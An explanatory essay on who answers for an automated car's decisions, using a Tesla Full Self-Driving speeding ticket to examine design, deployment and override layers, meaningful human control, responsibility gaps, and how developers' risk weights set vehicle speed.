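# Who answers for an AI decision: developers, users, human override and the system itself

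## What does it mean to divide accountability for an AI decision into layers?

Accountability is the duty to explain and justify a decision to someone who can question it and impose consequences. When an AI system makes the decision, that duty is hard to assign because several people have usually shaped the result. Developers chose the technology and decided how much weight to give each of its goals. A user or an organisation later decided to hand a task over to it. Someone may also have had the chance to stop the system while it was acting. Dividing accountability into layers means asking, at each of these points, who decided what, what they knew, and what others can fairly demand of them. The speed of an automated car is a good test case because radar can measure it, and every extra km/h saves the occupants time but increases the risk to people outside the car.

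In July 2026 Fred Lambert, editor in chief of the electric-vehicle news site Electrek, got a speeding ticket in Quebec while supervising his Tesla as it drove itself. He describes the incident in *Tesla ‘Full Self-Driving’ got me a speeding ticket*. Less than two minutes after he switched on Full Self-Driving, Tesla's driver-assistance system, a police officer clocked the car at 78 km/h in a 50 km/h zone. Lambert says he had the system in Standard, the middle of five speed profiles, which are preset driving styles that control both speed and lane changes. His video shows that the system was active and that he was not pressing the accelerator, but it does not show the profile. There is only his word for that, and his complaint would be much weaker if he had picked the faster Hurry profile.

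Nobody typed in the speed of 78. Lambert chose Standard, though he would have preferred about 65. Before version 14 of the software, he could set a speed offset, which limited how far above the posted speed limit the car could go, and he used to set it to 15 km/h. People at Tesla decided how Standard should behave in general, and quite possibly none of them ever considered that road. The software produced the speed, but there may be no line of code that contains the figure. In version 15, a model with roughly 3 billion parameters outputs the driving actions, according to Teslarati's *Tesla FSD v15’s ‘Reality View’ has one complaint* (2026). Lambert was on version 14, which probably worked similarly.

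### Four meanings of "responsible"

Part of the trouble is that the word "responsible" covers at least four things, and the ticket comes out differently for each.

Causal contribution is the loosest layer. The software contributed to the 78 km/h, as did Lambert when he switched it on, the Tesla staff who tuned Standard, and the two guests, since he only turned the system on to show it to them. Because this layer includes everyone involved, it does little to settle who is accountable. A person can also be part of the causal chain without having any real say in the outcome. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, use the example of an operator whose whole job is to push a button by reflex when a light goes on.

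Moral responsibility is narrower. It means that someone can fairly be praised or blamed for an outcome, which on most accounts requires both control and knowledge. Lambert had a fair amount of each, since he could see his speed, he could brake, and he had been testing version 14 for months. He adds that other owners have had the same trouble on this road, but doesn't say whether he knew that before the stop. If he did, the case against him is much stronger. The people at Tesla had no control over the car that weekend, but they had a lot of control over which settings he could choose.

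Accountability concerns who has to explain what happened. Lambert had to explain it at the roadside to an officer who could fine him. Tesla doesn't have to explain anything at a traffic stop, although it is far better placed than Lambert to find out why Standard went to 78. This seems to bother Lambert most. He accepts the fine, but writes that "responsibility runs both ways" and that if Tesla wants him accountable for the speed, it should give him back the tool to set it.

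Liability is the legal duty to pay or to take a punishment, and it can exist without moral fault. Here it fell on the driver. Police in Parker, Colorado, gave the same answer in August 2026 to a Tesla owner who told them he wasn't driving, according to TechRadar's *'I wasn’t driving. I had Autopilot on'*. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven note that some forms of liability require only a fairly simple causal link, while criminal responsibility usually also requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity.

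Writers use these terms differently, which causes a lot of confusion. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* (Kozlovski, 2025) uses "accountability" to mean being a fit target of blame or praise, which is moral responsibility in the sense above. It uses "answerability" for being in a position to explain a decision, and "attributability" for whether an action reflects the agent's own values and commitments. By that last measure, 78 km/h was hardly Lambert's speed, because he wanted 65. But he left the system running, so he may not be able to disown the difference.

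### The design, deployment and override layers

The three layers separate the decisions by when somebody takes them and by what that person can know at the time.

| Layer | Who acts | When | What they can know | In Lambert's case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Developers, who choose sensors, software, objectives, limits and available settings | Long before the trip, and again with each software update | How the system tends to behave over many roads, but not this road or this driver | Five profiles and no speed offset |
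| Deployment | A user or organisation that hands over control, and picks where, when and with which settings | At or shortly before the handover | The road, the weather, the purpose of the trip and past experience with the system, but little of how the software arrives at a speed | Standard, on a 50 km/h road, as a demonstration |
| Override | A person who can correct the system while it acts | Within seconds | The current speed and the view ahead, but not what the software will do next | He reports no intervention before the radar reading |

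A layer is a decision point, not a person, and Lambert occupied two within two minutes. In a company that runs a fleet, a manager might decide on deployment while an employee in the driving seat holds the override. In that case, what the manager knew is no help to the employee.

The boundaries between layers can also shift. Drivers set the old speed offset in advance, which puts it in the deployment layer, but Lambert recalls that he could also adjust it while driving with the scroll wheel on the steering wheel, which made it an override control too. When Tesla removed it, part of the decision about speed moved into the design layer. Design also continues after the car leaves the factory. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *特斯拉确认不会恢复 FSD 用户自定义最高速度功能，引发车主不满* (August 2026), reported that the profiles can change markedly from one update to the next, and that some owners found Standard too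 fast while others found that even Mad Max drove below the limit. An update can therefore make what a driver has learned about Standard inaccurate.

Lambert doesn't say how long the override layer lasted in this case, but suppose, as a rough illustration, that the car was doing 50 km/h and sped up gently, at a steady 1 metre per second squared. It would reach 78 km/h in about eight seconds, and it would pass 65, the most that Lambert would have allowed, a little under four seconds before that. On these assumptions, he had about four seconds to step in before the car reached 78, plus however long it held that speed. *Designing Automated Vehicle and Traffic Systems towards Meaningful Human Control* (Calvert, Johnsen and George, 2023) cites a range of 2 to 26 seconds for drivers of automated vehicles to take over. The comparison is loose, because a driver who is supervising properly should already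 be watching the speed, but four seconds is not long for someone who is also explaining the car to guests.

How much accountability is left for the override layer depends on the kind of automation. The usual scale, from the engineering body SAE International, runs from 0 to 5. At Level 2, driver assistance, the car steers and controls its speed while a human must supervise at all times. Despite its name, Tesla's system is at Level 2, as SlashGear's *Man Gets Busted For Speeding* points out. At Level 4, driverless operation, the system does all the driving within its operational design domain, meaning the roads, weather and speeds it was built for, and it needs no human to take over. Someone who gets into a Level 4 car has still made a deployment decision, but the override layer has either disappeared or moved to another person, perhaps an employee in a back-up control centre. If Lambert had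 been riding in such a car, it is hard to see what he should have done about the 78 km/h.

### Michon's levels of driving

In 1985, the traffic psychologist John Michon described driving as three layers of tasks. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019), in *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, take this as the classic engineering notion of control. Strategic planning settles the trip, tactical manoeuvring deals with situations along the way, and operational control is the handling of the wheel and pedals. The higher tasks coordinate and constrain the lower ones. Lambert's decision to take his guests along that road was strategic, the choice of speed was most naturally tactical, and the pressure on the accelerator, which he left to the software, was operational.

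Michon uses "strategic" to mean planning a trip. Delegating the driving to software is a separate decision that belongs to the deployment layer, though people may well want to call it strategic too. A driver can plan a route in detail and still do all the driving, or delegate all the driving with no destination in mind, which is roughly what happens on a demonstration ride.

Michon's model fits partial automation well, since the car takes over the lower tasks and the driver keeps the higher ones. But Mecacci and Santoni de Sio think its standard for control is too weak. If a person controls a system whenever its behaviour responds to their plans at any level, then a passenger who has only said "home" is in control of the car. The model also treats human and artificial controllers alike, so it describes who performs each task but not who should answer for it. Software that reliably moves the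 wheels has operational control in the same sense as a driver, yet only the driver can answer for a mistake.

### Many hands, and the responsibility gap

When several people shape a decision that causes harm, each can blame the others, and it is hard to say which of them should answer for it, or for how much. This is known as the problem of many hands. It becomes more difficult as technology grows more complex, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility*. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give an example from aviation. A pilot has a duty to check the equipment before relying on it, but the check depends on engineers, inspectors, mechanics and administrative staff, any of whom may have failed at their own part. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021) add in *Meaningful human control* that when many users with different expertise deal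 with one system, responsibility can become so diffuse that nobody feels morally engaged.

A responsibility gap arises when a harm seems to call for blame but no person had enough control or knowledge to deserve it. This is harder to resolve than the problem of many hands, where there may be enough blame and the difficulty is dividing it. Real cases can look like either. After an automated test car operated by Uber killed the pedestrian Elaine Herzberg in 2018, people named the designers, the software engineers, the test driver on board, the legislators who had allowed the car onto public roads, and Uber as possibly responsible. Kozlovski gives the case as an example of what writers discuss as a potential gap, because several parties might be responsible but none seems to meet the usual conditions for responsibility.

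The idea goes back to *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004), which argues that a person is responsible for an action only if she knew the particular facts around it and could freely choose among alternatives. The operating manual of an ordinary machine lists what the machine will do, and so passes control from the manufacturer to the operator. If the machine departs from the manual, responsibility goes back to the manufacturer. In Matthias's example, someone who uses a candle properly and burns the house down is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. He contrasts this with a machine that keeps learning after delivery, such as an elevator system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower. One day it leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, he misses a meeting, and the company loses a lot of money. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the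 system had changed its own parameters in use, and neither could the people in the building. Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he thinks unrealistic, or accept that there are harms for which it cannot justly blame anyone.

An outcome that nobody could predict may still be someone's responsibility. A person who settles an important matter by tossing a coin cannot predict the result but, as Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven remark, has knowingly chosen a random method and cannot blame the coin. Matthias partly concedes the point in a footnote, where he allows that the elevator's maker might be responsible for selling it without proper warning of the dangers, but he treats this as a separate question. In a layered account it is part of the same question, because the design layer includes the decision whether to sell a system that nobody can predict in detail,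 and with what warnings and limits. Responsibility gaps may still occur (philosophers dispute this, as Kozlovski notes), but anyone who claims to have found one should first have looked at every layer.

Lambert's ticket is not a gap in Matthias's sense, because nothing suggests that the car had learned anything on the road, and someone with knowledge was sitting in it and could brake. Some of the other gaps that Calvert and colleagues list fit better. Besides the culpability gap, where no human is a legitimate target of blame, they take three more from earlier work. In a public accountability gap, citizens cannot get an explanation for a public agency's decision. In a moral accountability gap, people lose some of their capacity to make sense of their own conduct and explain it to one another. In an active responsibility gap, those who design or use a system are not aware of their obligations,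 or not able or motivated to meet them. Lambert can say that he chose Standard but not why Standard meant 78, which looks like a small moral accountability gap, even though a culprit is easy to find.

### Tracking and tracing

Campaigners against autonomous weapons had been calling for "meaningful human control" without a worked-out account of what it requires beyond having a human somewhere in the chain. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven set out to supply one. They began from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of responsibility for everyday actions, under which a person answers for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is the person's own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven widened the process to include machines and more than one human, and arrived at two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

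The tracking condition requires the whole system, including the people in it, to respond to the relevant facts and to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances. This means that if the reasons or the facts had been different, the system's behaviour would have been different too. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues compare this to a thermometer, in which the mercury responds to temperature but not humidity. Good results alone do not show tracking. One image classifier learned to tell wolves from huskies without mistakes, but only because most of the wolf photographs had snow in the background, so it would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf.

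The tracing condition requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to understand, or be in a position to understand, what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also be in a position to understand that others may legitimately hold them to account for those effects. The name comes from a familiar argument in moral philosophy. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car when it crashes, but responsibility traces back to the earlier decision to drink and drive.

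Tracing requires the same person to understand the system's limits and accept responsibility for its use, and organisations tend to fail at this. Programmers may know a weapon's limits but assume that its use is the commander's business, while the commander accepts responsibility but overestimates the weapon. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio describe the same split between carmakers, who know their system's limits but pass responsibility on through terms and conditions, and drivers, who accept it without knowing those limits. They are thinking of cases such as the 2016 crash in which a Tesla on Autopilot failed to recognise a lorry crossing the road and the Tesla's driver died. He may not have been properly trained to supervise such a car, and the system's name may have misled him.

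Lambert does better on tracing than that driver. He knew the software well and writes that he is always responsible for the vehicle when it is engaged. The car does badly on tracking, because he wanted 65 km/h and it did 78, and the settings gave him no way to enforce his speed except a profile he finds too slow. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would probably agree that a wish to drive 15 km/h over the limit isn't a relevant moral reason, since they expect an automated car to comply always with the traffic rules that public authorities set, and only sometimes with unwritten conventions. Lambert thinks nobody wants a car doing exactly 50 while the traffic around it does 60. The tracking test can't resolve this disagreement about whose reasons should count, but driving at 78 fails the test on both views. So a decision can have a person who properly answers for it and still be under poor control,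 and fining that person doesn't change the settings.

### From distant reasons to immediate ones

To handle the reasons of several people at once, Mecacci and Santoni de Sio place them on a scale according to how closely they influence what the system does. They don't say whose reasons should win. Intentions to brake, accelerate or steer right are the closest. Plans, such as driving home, are further away, and the norms and values of a society, which a government expresses in laws, are further still. Distant reasons are usually older and more complex, and they take effect through nearer ones, so a plan to get home is carried out as a series of turns and changes of speed. Only the order matters, so a vehicle on Mars that obeys a steering command from Earth after a delay of around 14 minutes is still responding to an immediate reason.

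Different people typically hold the reasons at different distances, with drivers towards the near end and governments towards the far end. More than one of them can be in control at the same time. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio draw on the philosopher Donald Davidson's observation that a single action has many true explanations, some narrow and some wide. For example, a car steers right because the driver wants to leave the motorway, and also because she wants an early night. The question "Who chose 78?" likewise has several compatible answers. Somebody at Tesla chose to let Standard exceed the limit, Lambert chose Standard, and Lambert then let it run.

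This scale is the theoretical basis for layers, although Mecacci and Santoni de Sio do not draw the design, deployment and override layers themselves. They treat the scale as continuous and say it can be divided into more or fewer classes to suit the context. The three layers divide it roughly where the decision passes to another person, or to the same person at a later moment. The fit is imperfect because the scale orders reasons, and a single person can have reasons at several points on it. The driver in the 2016 crash wanted both to leave the controls alone and to arrive safely. His car let him leave the controls alone but could not ensure that he arrived safely, because it didn't detect the lorry and had no way to detect that he was unready and pull over in response.

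The two philosophers suggest two rules to show how a designer might use the scale. The system responds to an immediate reason only if it does not conflict with a more distant one, and among the reasons that remain it follows the most immediate. In their story, a driver called John wants to get past the scene of an accident and go home. His car overrides the accelerator, pulls over and tells him to help, because the duty to rescue is more distant than his plan. On Lambert's road, the same rules would hold the car to 50, since the speed limit is more distant than his wish to do 65. They present this as one of several possible policies, which favours safety and public rules over the driver's freedom, and they expect reasonable people to disagree about it.

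They also conclude that more human intervention does not always mean more human control. In the case of the speed offset, a software-enforced cap at 65 would have involved more automation than a foot hovering over the brake, but it would have followed Lambert's reasons better.

Distance on the scale does not by itself determine blame, since a remote decision can be the worst one in the chain. Getting from control to responsibility requires a further principle. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues propose that the responsibility people attribute to a human should match that human's ability and authority to control the system. Lambert had the ability and authority to brake, but not to decide what Standard meant on a 50 km/h road. Teslarati's *Tesla faces Full Self-Driving pushback in EU over ‘speeding’* (June 2026) applied much the same idea to the driver: if drivers could again set a maximum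 speed, a driver pulled over by the police could no longer argue about whose speed it was.

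## What do developers decide when they choose the technology and set the weights?

The developers of an automated car limit how fast it can go and still stop in time when they choose its sensors, computers and brakes. They also set the objective weights, the numbers that define how much saving time counts against avoiding harm, and these weights determine which speed under that limit the software selects.

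Goodall (2014) argues in *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* that no car can be both fast and completely safe, so better technology does not make the weights unnecessary. A passenger car at 100 km/h needs three seconds to stop and a loaded lorry needs eight, and nobody can reliably predict what other road users will do in that time. Some risk remains even with perfect sensing and hardware that never fails, so the vehicle, or its programmer in advance, has to decide how much risk to accept and who should bear it.

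### How technology caps safe speed

A car can stop for something in its path only if the distance it covers before the brakes bite, plus the distance it covers while braking, fits within the distance it can see:

v·t + v²/(2d) ≤ s

Here v is the speed, t the delay between the obstacle coming into view and the brakes biting, d the braking rate and s the sight distance. The second term is there because a car that brakes evenly takes v/d seconds to stop and averages half its starting speed on the way. Solving for v gives the highest speed that passes:

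v = √(d²t² + 2ds) − d·t

For example, a car with 30 m of visibility might brake at 7 m/s², roughly a hard stop on a dry road. The highest speed from which it can stop within that distance is about 62 km/h with a reaction delay of 0.5 seconds and about 45 km/h with a delay of 1.5 seconds. If the slower-reacting car is driving at 62 km/h when an obstacle appears 30 m ahead, it travels 26 m before it starts braking and hits the obstacle at about 56 km/h.

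On a road with 30 m of sight, the cap would be only 74 km/h even with no delay, so no computer could make 78 km/h safe there. Lambert doesn't give his car's sight distance. On a clear, straight road, 78 km/h might be well under the cap, since with a half-second delay the car would need only 44 m. But the formula assumes that the obstacle is visible from the full distance. If a child steps out from behind a parked van 10 m ahead, the cap falls to about 32 km/h.

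Developers influence each of these quantities. The sensors and their position on the car affect s, the brakes and tyres affect d, and the computing affects t. Developers also decide whether the software slows the car in bad weather. If a wet road reduces braking to 4 m/s², the cap falls from 62 km/h to 49 km/h.

The delay depends on the accuracy required as well as the speed of the chips. *Fast or Accurate?* (Cooper and Levy, 2022) describes an automated car as a network of sensors, each with a partial view of the road, whose readings the software has to reconcile before it can act. One camera may detect a pedestrian before another does. Waiting makes the combined picture more accurate but leaves less time to use it, so engineers have to decide how much accuracy is enough. Other systems involve the same trade-off with less at stake. A cash machine responds more slowly to make sure that the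 balance is right, while a social media site responds at once and sometimes shows comments out of order.

For a car, the best compromise between speed and certainty changes with the surroundings. If the software detects what may be a pedestrian far ahead on an empty country road, it can probably safely take longer to make sure. Cooper and Levy warn that in a busy city, taking an extra half-second to become certain could be catastrophic. In the illustration above, an extra half-second lowers the cap from 62 to 53 km/h. Cooper and Levy conclude that developers need something like a movable dial rather than a fixed setting. Acting sooner is also risky, because a car that brakes abruptly for nothing can injure its passengers.

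Cooper and Levy interpret the Uber crash that killed Elaine Herzberg in 2018 partly as a failure to manage this trade-off. The sensors gave conflicting information about whether someone was in front of the car, and for more than six seconds the software had no adequate way to resolve the conflict. They acknowledge other failures, including an inattentive back-up driver. But the road was otherwise empty, so the car could probably have slowed down while the software identified what was there. Slowing down would have helped because, in the stopping formula, a lower v allows a longer t. Providing no rule for what the car should do in uncertain situations is still a design decision, and it was a bad one in this case.

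Manufacturers can make such decisions deep in the software, without public debate. Cooper and Levy want computer scientists to build tools that would show regulators how a particular car handles the trade-off, both before it goes on sale and after a crash. They cite Facebook's tools for detecting inaccuracies as a precedent, though a social network is very different from a car. Even without such tools, it seems fair to expect a manufacturer to say what delay, braking rate and sight distance it assumed for a given speed. An outsider could check those numbers on a test track.

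### How the weights pick a speed under the cap

Below the cap, going faster saves time and adds risk. A simple model gives each kilometre a cost with two parts:

cost per km = a/v + b·v⁴

The weight a is the value of an hour, and since a kilometre takes 1/v hours, a/v is the cost of the time. The term b·v⁴ is the cost of the fatal risk, on the assumption that this risk rises with the fourth power of speed. The cost is lowest where a little more speed would add as much in risk as it saved in time, which is where a/v² = 4b·v³. The best speed by this measure is therefore:

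v* = (a/4b)^(1/5)

The formula is only an illustration, and no carmaker is known to use it, but it shows how sensitive risk is to the weights. Doubling the weight on time raises the speed by only 15%, because of the fifth root, but raises the fatal risk by 74%. Only the ratio of a to b matters, so developers would get the same result if they left a unchanged and counted only half of the risk. A company might do that without meaning any harm, for instance if it focused mainly on its customers' safety and half of the risk fell on people outside the car.

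The formula can also be used to work out the weights from a speed. On the same road, the weight on time relative to harm must be about nine times as high for a car that does 78 km/h as for one that does 50, since the ratio is proportional to the fifth power of speed. Compared with the 65 km/h that Lambert wanted, the factor is about 2.5. Going at 78 instead of 65 would save him about nine seconds per kilometre and roughly double the fatal risk. Nobody explained the choice to him in those terms, and a driver who heard it that way might well think it a poor trade-off.

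Suppose, for illustration, that developers value an hour at 15 euros and a death at 3 million. At the best speed, the time costs four times as much as the risk. At 50 km/h the time costs 30 cents per kilometre, so 50 is the best speed only if the risk costs 7.5 cents per kilometre, which means one death every 40 million km. If the car is five times safer than that, the best speed is 69 km/h. A planner that followed these weights with no separate limit would therefore exceed the speed limit because the car was safe.

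This means that better technology improves safety less than people might expect. The number b combines the weight the developers give to a death with how dangerous the car is at a given speed. Suppose better sensors halve that danger and the weights stay the same. At the old speed, the risk would fall by 50%. But the best speed rises by 15%, so the risk falls by only 13% and the rest of the improvement goes into faster driving.

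This isn't necessarily wrong. In the model, the time cost and the risk to pedestrians both fall by 13%. But the occupants get all of the saved time, while pedestrians get only part of the possible reduction in risk. A company could truthfully announce that its car was half as dangerous at any given speed, even though pedestrians were only about an eighth safer. To give pedestrians the full benefit, the developers would have to keep the speed the same, either with a fixed limit or by doubling the weight on harm. It is fair to expect developers to say, when they release an upgrade, whether they kept the speed the same or let it rise.

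### Does fatal risk really rise with the fourth power of speed?

The fourth power comes from the Power Model, which the Swedish traffic researcher Göran Nilsson developed from his work on his country's speed-limit experiments. In the model, if average speed changes by some ratio, the number of injury accidents changes by the square of that ratio, accidents with deaths or serious injuries by its cube, and fatal accidents by its fourth power. Deaths rise faster still, since a fatal accident can kill more than one person. Researchers in several countries had used the model for many years before Nilsson (2004), in *Traffic Safety Dimensions and the Power Model*, tested it on wide two-lane rural roads in Sweden. He found that it held for accidents and injuries but underestimated the effect on deaths.

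Later estimates mostly point the same way. In *Updated estimates of the relationship between speed and road safety*, Elvik, Vadeby and colleagues (2019) combined studies of new speed limits and enforcement changes that had altered traffic speeds in 13 countries. They left out speed humps and similar measures because these also change the road. Simply pooling their 18 estimates for deaths gave an exponent of 4.4, while curves fitted to the data gave 5.5 to 6.7. For injury accidents they found an exponent of roughly 4, about twice the earlier figure.

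So 4 is cautious for deaths. The table shows what happens to the illustration with other exponents.

| Exponent | What it roughly describes | Speed if the weight on time doubles | Risk if the weight on time doubles | Risk if technology halves b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Injury accidents in the original model | +26% | +59% | −21% |
| 4 | Fatal accidents in the original model | +15% | +74% | −13% |
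| 4.4 | Deaths, pooled estimate | +14% | +76% | −12% |
| 5.5 | Deaths, low end of the fitted curves | +11% | +80% | −10% |
| 6.7 | Deaths, high end of the fitted curves | +9% | +83% | −9% |

With a higher exponent, the car speeds up less, but the added risk is larger and people outside the car benefit even less from better technology.

A single exponent may not fit all speeds, though. Under the Power Model, slowing from 30 to 20 km/h cuts deaths by the same proportion as slowing from 90 to 60. In 2013 Elvik found that the exponent depends on the starting speed, so a 25% reduction from 100 km/h has a different effect from a 25% reduction from 20. The alternative is an exponential curve, on which each extra km/h multiplies the risk by the same factor. Both curves fitted the 2019 data very well, and the exponential one implied about 8% more deaths for every km/h. Using the exponential curve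 in the illustration changes the results, but halving the danger of the car still cuts the risk by far less than half. From a starting speed of 60 km/h, it cuts the risk by 18%, while doubling the weight on time raises speed by 10% and risk by 64%.

Applying any of this to Lambert's road raises more serious problems. The fourth power makes 78 km/h about six times as deadly as 50, but *The power model of the relationship between speed and road safety*, a review of 115 studies, found that speed has less effect on safety in urban areas than in rural ones. The 2019 paper's curve for deaths covers only speeds from 55 to 125 km/h, and its upper end is hardly believable because it implies that slowing from 125 to 95 would almost eliminate deaths. The research mostly concerns the average speed of traffic, not the speed of one car, although Elvik and colleagues conclude that the relationship is the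 same for individual drivers.

The formula also leaves out everyone else's speed. Elvik (2014), in *Speed and road safety*, reports that accidents increase when speeds on a road vary more, but that this could not yet be modeled mathematically. There may therefore be some safety argument for Lambert's wish to keep pace with surrounding traffic, but not one that would justify 78.

The exponents describe roads full of human drivers, and the curve for software with a fixed reaction time might be much sharper. In the earlier illustration, a car with a half-second delay and 30 m of sight can just stop from 62 km/h. From 70 km/h, it would hit the obstacle at about 35 km/h. A smooth curve averaged over many drivers and roads hides that jump, which is one reason for developers to treat the cap as a fixed limit instead of trading it off against other goals.

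### A planner with its weights written down

Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, built a planner of this kind and published the code. At every time step, it generates many possible trajectories, each a path with speeds, and estimates the risk each poses to every nearby road user. It sorts them into levels of validity, partly by whether they stay below a maximum acceptable risk. From the best available level, it picks the trajectory that scores lowest on its cost function, follows it for one step and starts again.

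The planner defines risk as the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would do. The probability comes from a neural network that predicts where other road users are likely to go. Harm is scored from 0 to 1 on a scale fitted to American crash records, and depends on the two parties' masses and speeds, the angle of the collision and the point of impact. It excludes property damage and personal characteristics such as age. The physics already makes the harm unequal, because the lighter party's speed changes more. If an 1,800 kg car hits a 75 kg pedestrian at 50 km/h (masses assumed for illustration), the planner's formula gives a speed change of 48 km/h for the pedestrian and 2 km/h for the car.

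The planner's total score combines risk, comfort and mobility (getting to the destination quickly). The risk part is based on four principles. The planner is designed to reduce the average risk across all road users, to keep differences in risk between them small, and to avoid the worst possible injury even if it is unlikely. It also gives less weight to the risk to people who create that risk, for instance by breaking a traffic rule. This discount can never reach 100%, because the planner would then ignore the risk to them altogether. Goodall would probably still be uneasy about it, since he thinks a car should protect the people at fault too. Geisslinger and colleagues concede that the software cannot tell a careless pedestrian from one who is running for his life.

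The maximum acceptable risk resembles the cap in the stopping calculation, and the cost function resembles that calculation's trade-off between time and harm. The planner is stricter than the simple formula in one respect. If no trajectory meets the requirements, it considers only risk and ignores comfort and mobility, so saving time no longer matters in such an emergency.

Geisslinger and colleagues tested the ethical planner in 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios against a "selfish" planner that considered only the risk to its own car and a standard planner that did not consider risk. They compared the 100 highest risks for each group of road users. The ethical and selfish planners both reduced risk for every group compared with the standard one. The risk to the car itself was about the same with the ethical planner as with the selfish one, but the risk to pedestrians and cyclists was significantly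 lower.

The evidence is weaker for harm in the simulated accidents. Total harm to pedestrians and cyclists was about the same under the ethical and selfish versions, which the paper attributes to inaccuracies in the risk model and the small number of accidents. The simulated road users also didn't react to the car, so the simulations couldn't test the responsibility principle.

The researchers used equal weights for the test. They don't specify what the real weights should be, but suggest that they come from a social consensus among all road users, perhaps with some room for individual choice. Equal weights are also a choice. The principles measure different things, so giving each the same weight does not mean that each has the same influence on the car. The researchers also compare the maximum acceptable risk to a speed limit, by which a public authority already weighs safety against traffic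 flow. The comparison is good, except that speed limits are posted for everyone to read. Developers of a planner like this could come close to that openness by publishing the weights. A critic could then run the same 2,000 scenarios with different weights and show who would have been better off.

### Whose reasons should the weights follow?

A social consensus requires someone to find out what people think matters. *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (Suryana, Calvert and colleagues, 2025) starts from the tracking condition for meaningful human control. The researchers interviewed 18 experts on automated vehicles, 12 from universities and 6 from industry, all but one based in the Netherlands, the United States or Britain. The experts answered open questions online about what a car should consider when it plans a manoeuvre and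 which moral aspects matter. The researchers then coded the answers separately and settled disagreements by discussion.

They sorted the reasons into 13 categories. Four also appear in Geisslinger's planner: minimising risk, efficiency, comfort and fairness. Five concern the car's place among other people: compliance with the law, social legitimacy, adaptation to local customs, acceptance by users and the public, and communication with other road users. One is environmental, and the other three concern operating the system: constant monitoring of the surroundings, clear warnings before a handover, and not counting on a driver to stay alert. Several categories rest on a single expert's remarks, so the list is better evidence of the variety of reasons than of how much support each has.

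One expert pointed out that insisting on zero risk could mean that a car never moves. Another thought that a car should match the speed of the surrounding traffic rather than the posted limit when keeping to the limit would increase the risk. The same expert thought that cars should obey the law at roundabouts even where local drivers routinely don't. This expert's two views are compatible only if someone can tell which local habits make the road safer.

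Suryana and colleagues then showed the experts a case in which an automated car, taking a passenger to an important meeting, comes up behind a cyclist going at half its speed. Double yellow lines forbid overtaking and no safe passing zone is in sight, but the opposite lane is empty at the moment. Experts who expected the car to stay behind the cyclist mostly cited the law and safety. Those who expected it to overtake gave a wider range of reasons, and several of them thought the human would take control and pass the cyclist.

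Of those who also said what the car should do, only the legal expert said explicitly that it should stay behind. Several others said it should overtake even though this would break the rule, because following for a long time could disrupt traffic, stress the cyclist and frustrate the passengers. The researchers infer from the answers as a whole that safety is not negotiable, that efficiency and comfort come after it, and that compliance with the law is conditional and often gives way when it conflicts with practical goals.

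A developer should be cautious about this order because it comes from how the experts talked and what they mentioned together. The researchers also asked for a ranking, but left those questions for later work. Their main question about the case was what would happen next, not what should happen. None of the 18 experts took part as a member of the public who might share the road with the car. If the weights are supposed to follow the reasons of everyone affected, a view among experts that the law is conditional cannot authorise a company to programme its cars to break it, though a legislature could decide to allow or forbid this.

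The case shows that safety can count on both sides. One expert took it as a reason to avoid a risky manoeuvre, another as a reason to avoid holding up the traffic. Suryana (2026) concludes in his doctoral thesis, *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles*, that human reasons do not work as fixed values or isolated terms in a cost function, because which action they support depends on the context. A cost function with fixed weights can still cope with a lot of context. As the delay behind the cyclist grows, so does its penalty, until it outweighs the penalty for crossing the line. If queuing traffic adds to the danger, a better risk model would include it. But this assumes that the developers thought of the queue in advance, and that crossing the line can be traded off against delay at all, which the legal expert did not accept.

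Suryana proposes leaving the existing planner in place and adding a supervisory layer that represents human reasons in a form software can use. The layer scores possible trajectories by how well they serve the reasons of the various people involved, with a function for the balance between them. That makes it easier to see whose interests a given manoeuvre served. But somebody still has to decide which people count, how to score their reasons and what a fair balance is. Geisslinger and colleagues left these same questions to a social consensus, and a developer who adopts such a layer has to answer them before the car leaves the factory.

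### What if the system has no weights to read?

All of this assumes that a developer can identify the weights. The billions of parameters in the model behind Tesla's version 15 are numbers adjusted during training, not objective weights. No engineer could pick out the one that trades a minute of Lambert's time against a pedestrian's safety. Someone might conclude that nobody set that trade-off and so nobody has to answer for it.

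Developers still settle the trade-off indirectly, for example through the data they choose. If a network learns by imitating human drivers and most of the recordings show people driving 60 in a 50 zone, it will tend to do the same unless someone filters those recordings out.

Developers also choose the training signal, which defines what counts as a mistake. As a simplified example, suppose that 60% of the recordings from a certain kind of road show a speed of 50 km/h and 40% show 70, with nothing visible to explain the difference. If the training penalises the square of each error, the network's best answer is the average, 58. If it penalises the plain size of the error, the best answer is the median, 50. The developers didn't set either speed directly, but their choice between two standard formulas made a difference of 8 km/h. Where developers train by trial and error instead, they have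 to reward progress and penalise crashes. Those rewards and penalties are objective weights in the ordinary sense, but they are applied during training, before the car is on the road.

Developers can also put a speed cap outside the network that overrides its output. Before they release an update, they decide which tests it has to pass, and whether a car that goes 28 km/h over the limit has failed. Leaving a weight out has much the same effect as setting it to zero. In simulations by Geisslinger and colleagues, the standard planner had no term for risk and exposed people to more of it than the other two planners did.

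The reply works well for accountability. A company can explain which recordings it used, what it rewarded, which limits it set and what it tested, and others can judge whether those choices were reasonable. If it cannot explain them because it kept no record, that is itself a failing. Outsiders can also estimate the trade-off by measuring the car's speed on many roads and working backwards with the formula above. The results may be inconsistent. If the car does 50 on one street and 78 on another equally dangerous street, its implied weight on time differs by a factor of nine, and no single set of values explains what it does. The developers would then have to explain the inconsistency as well.

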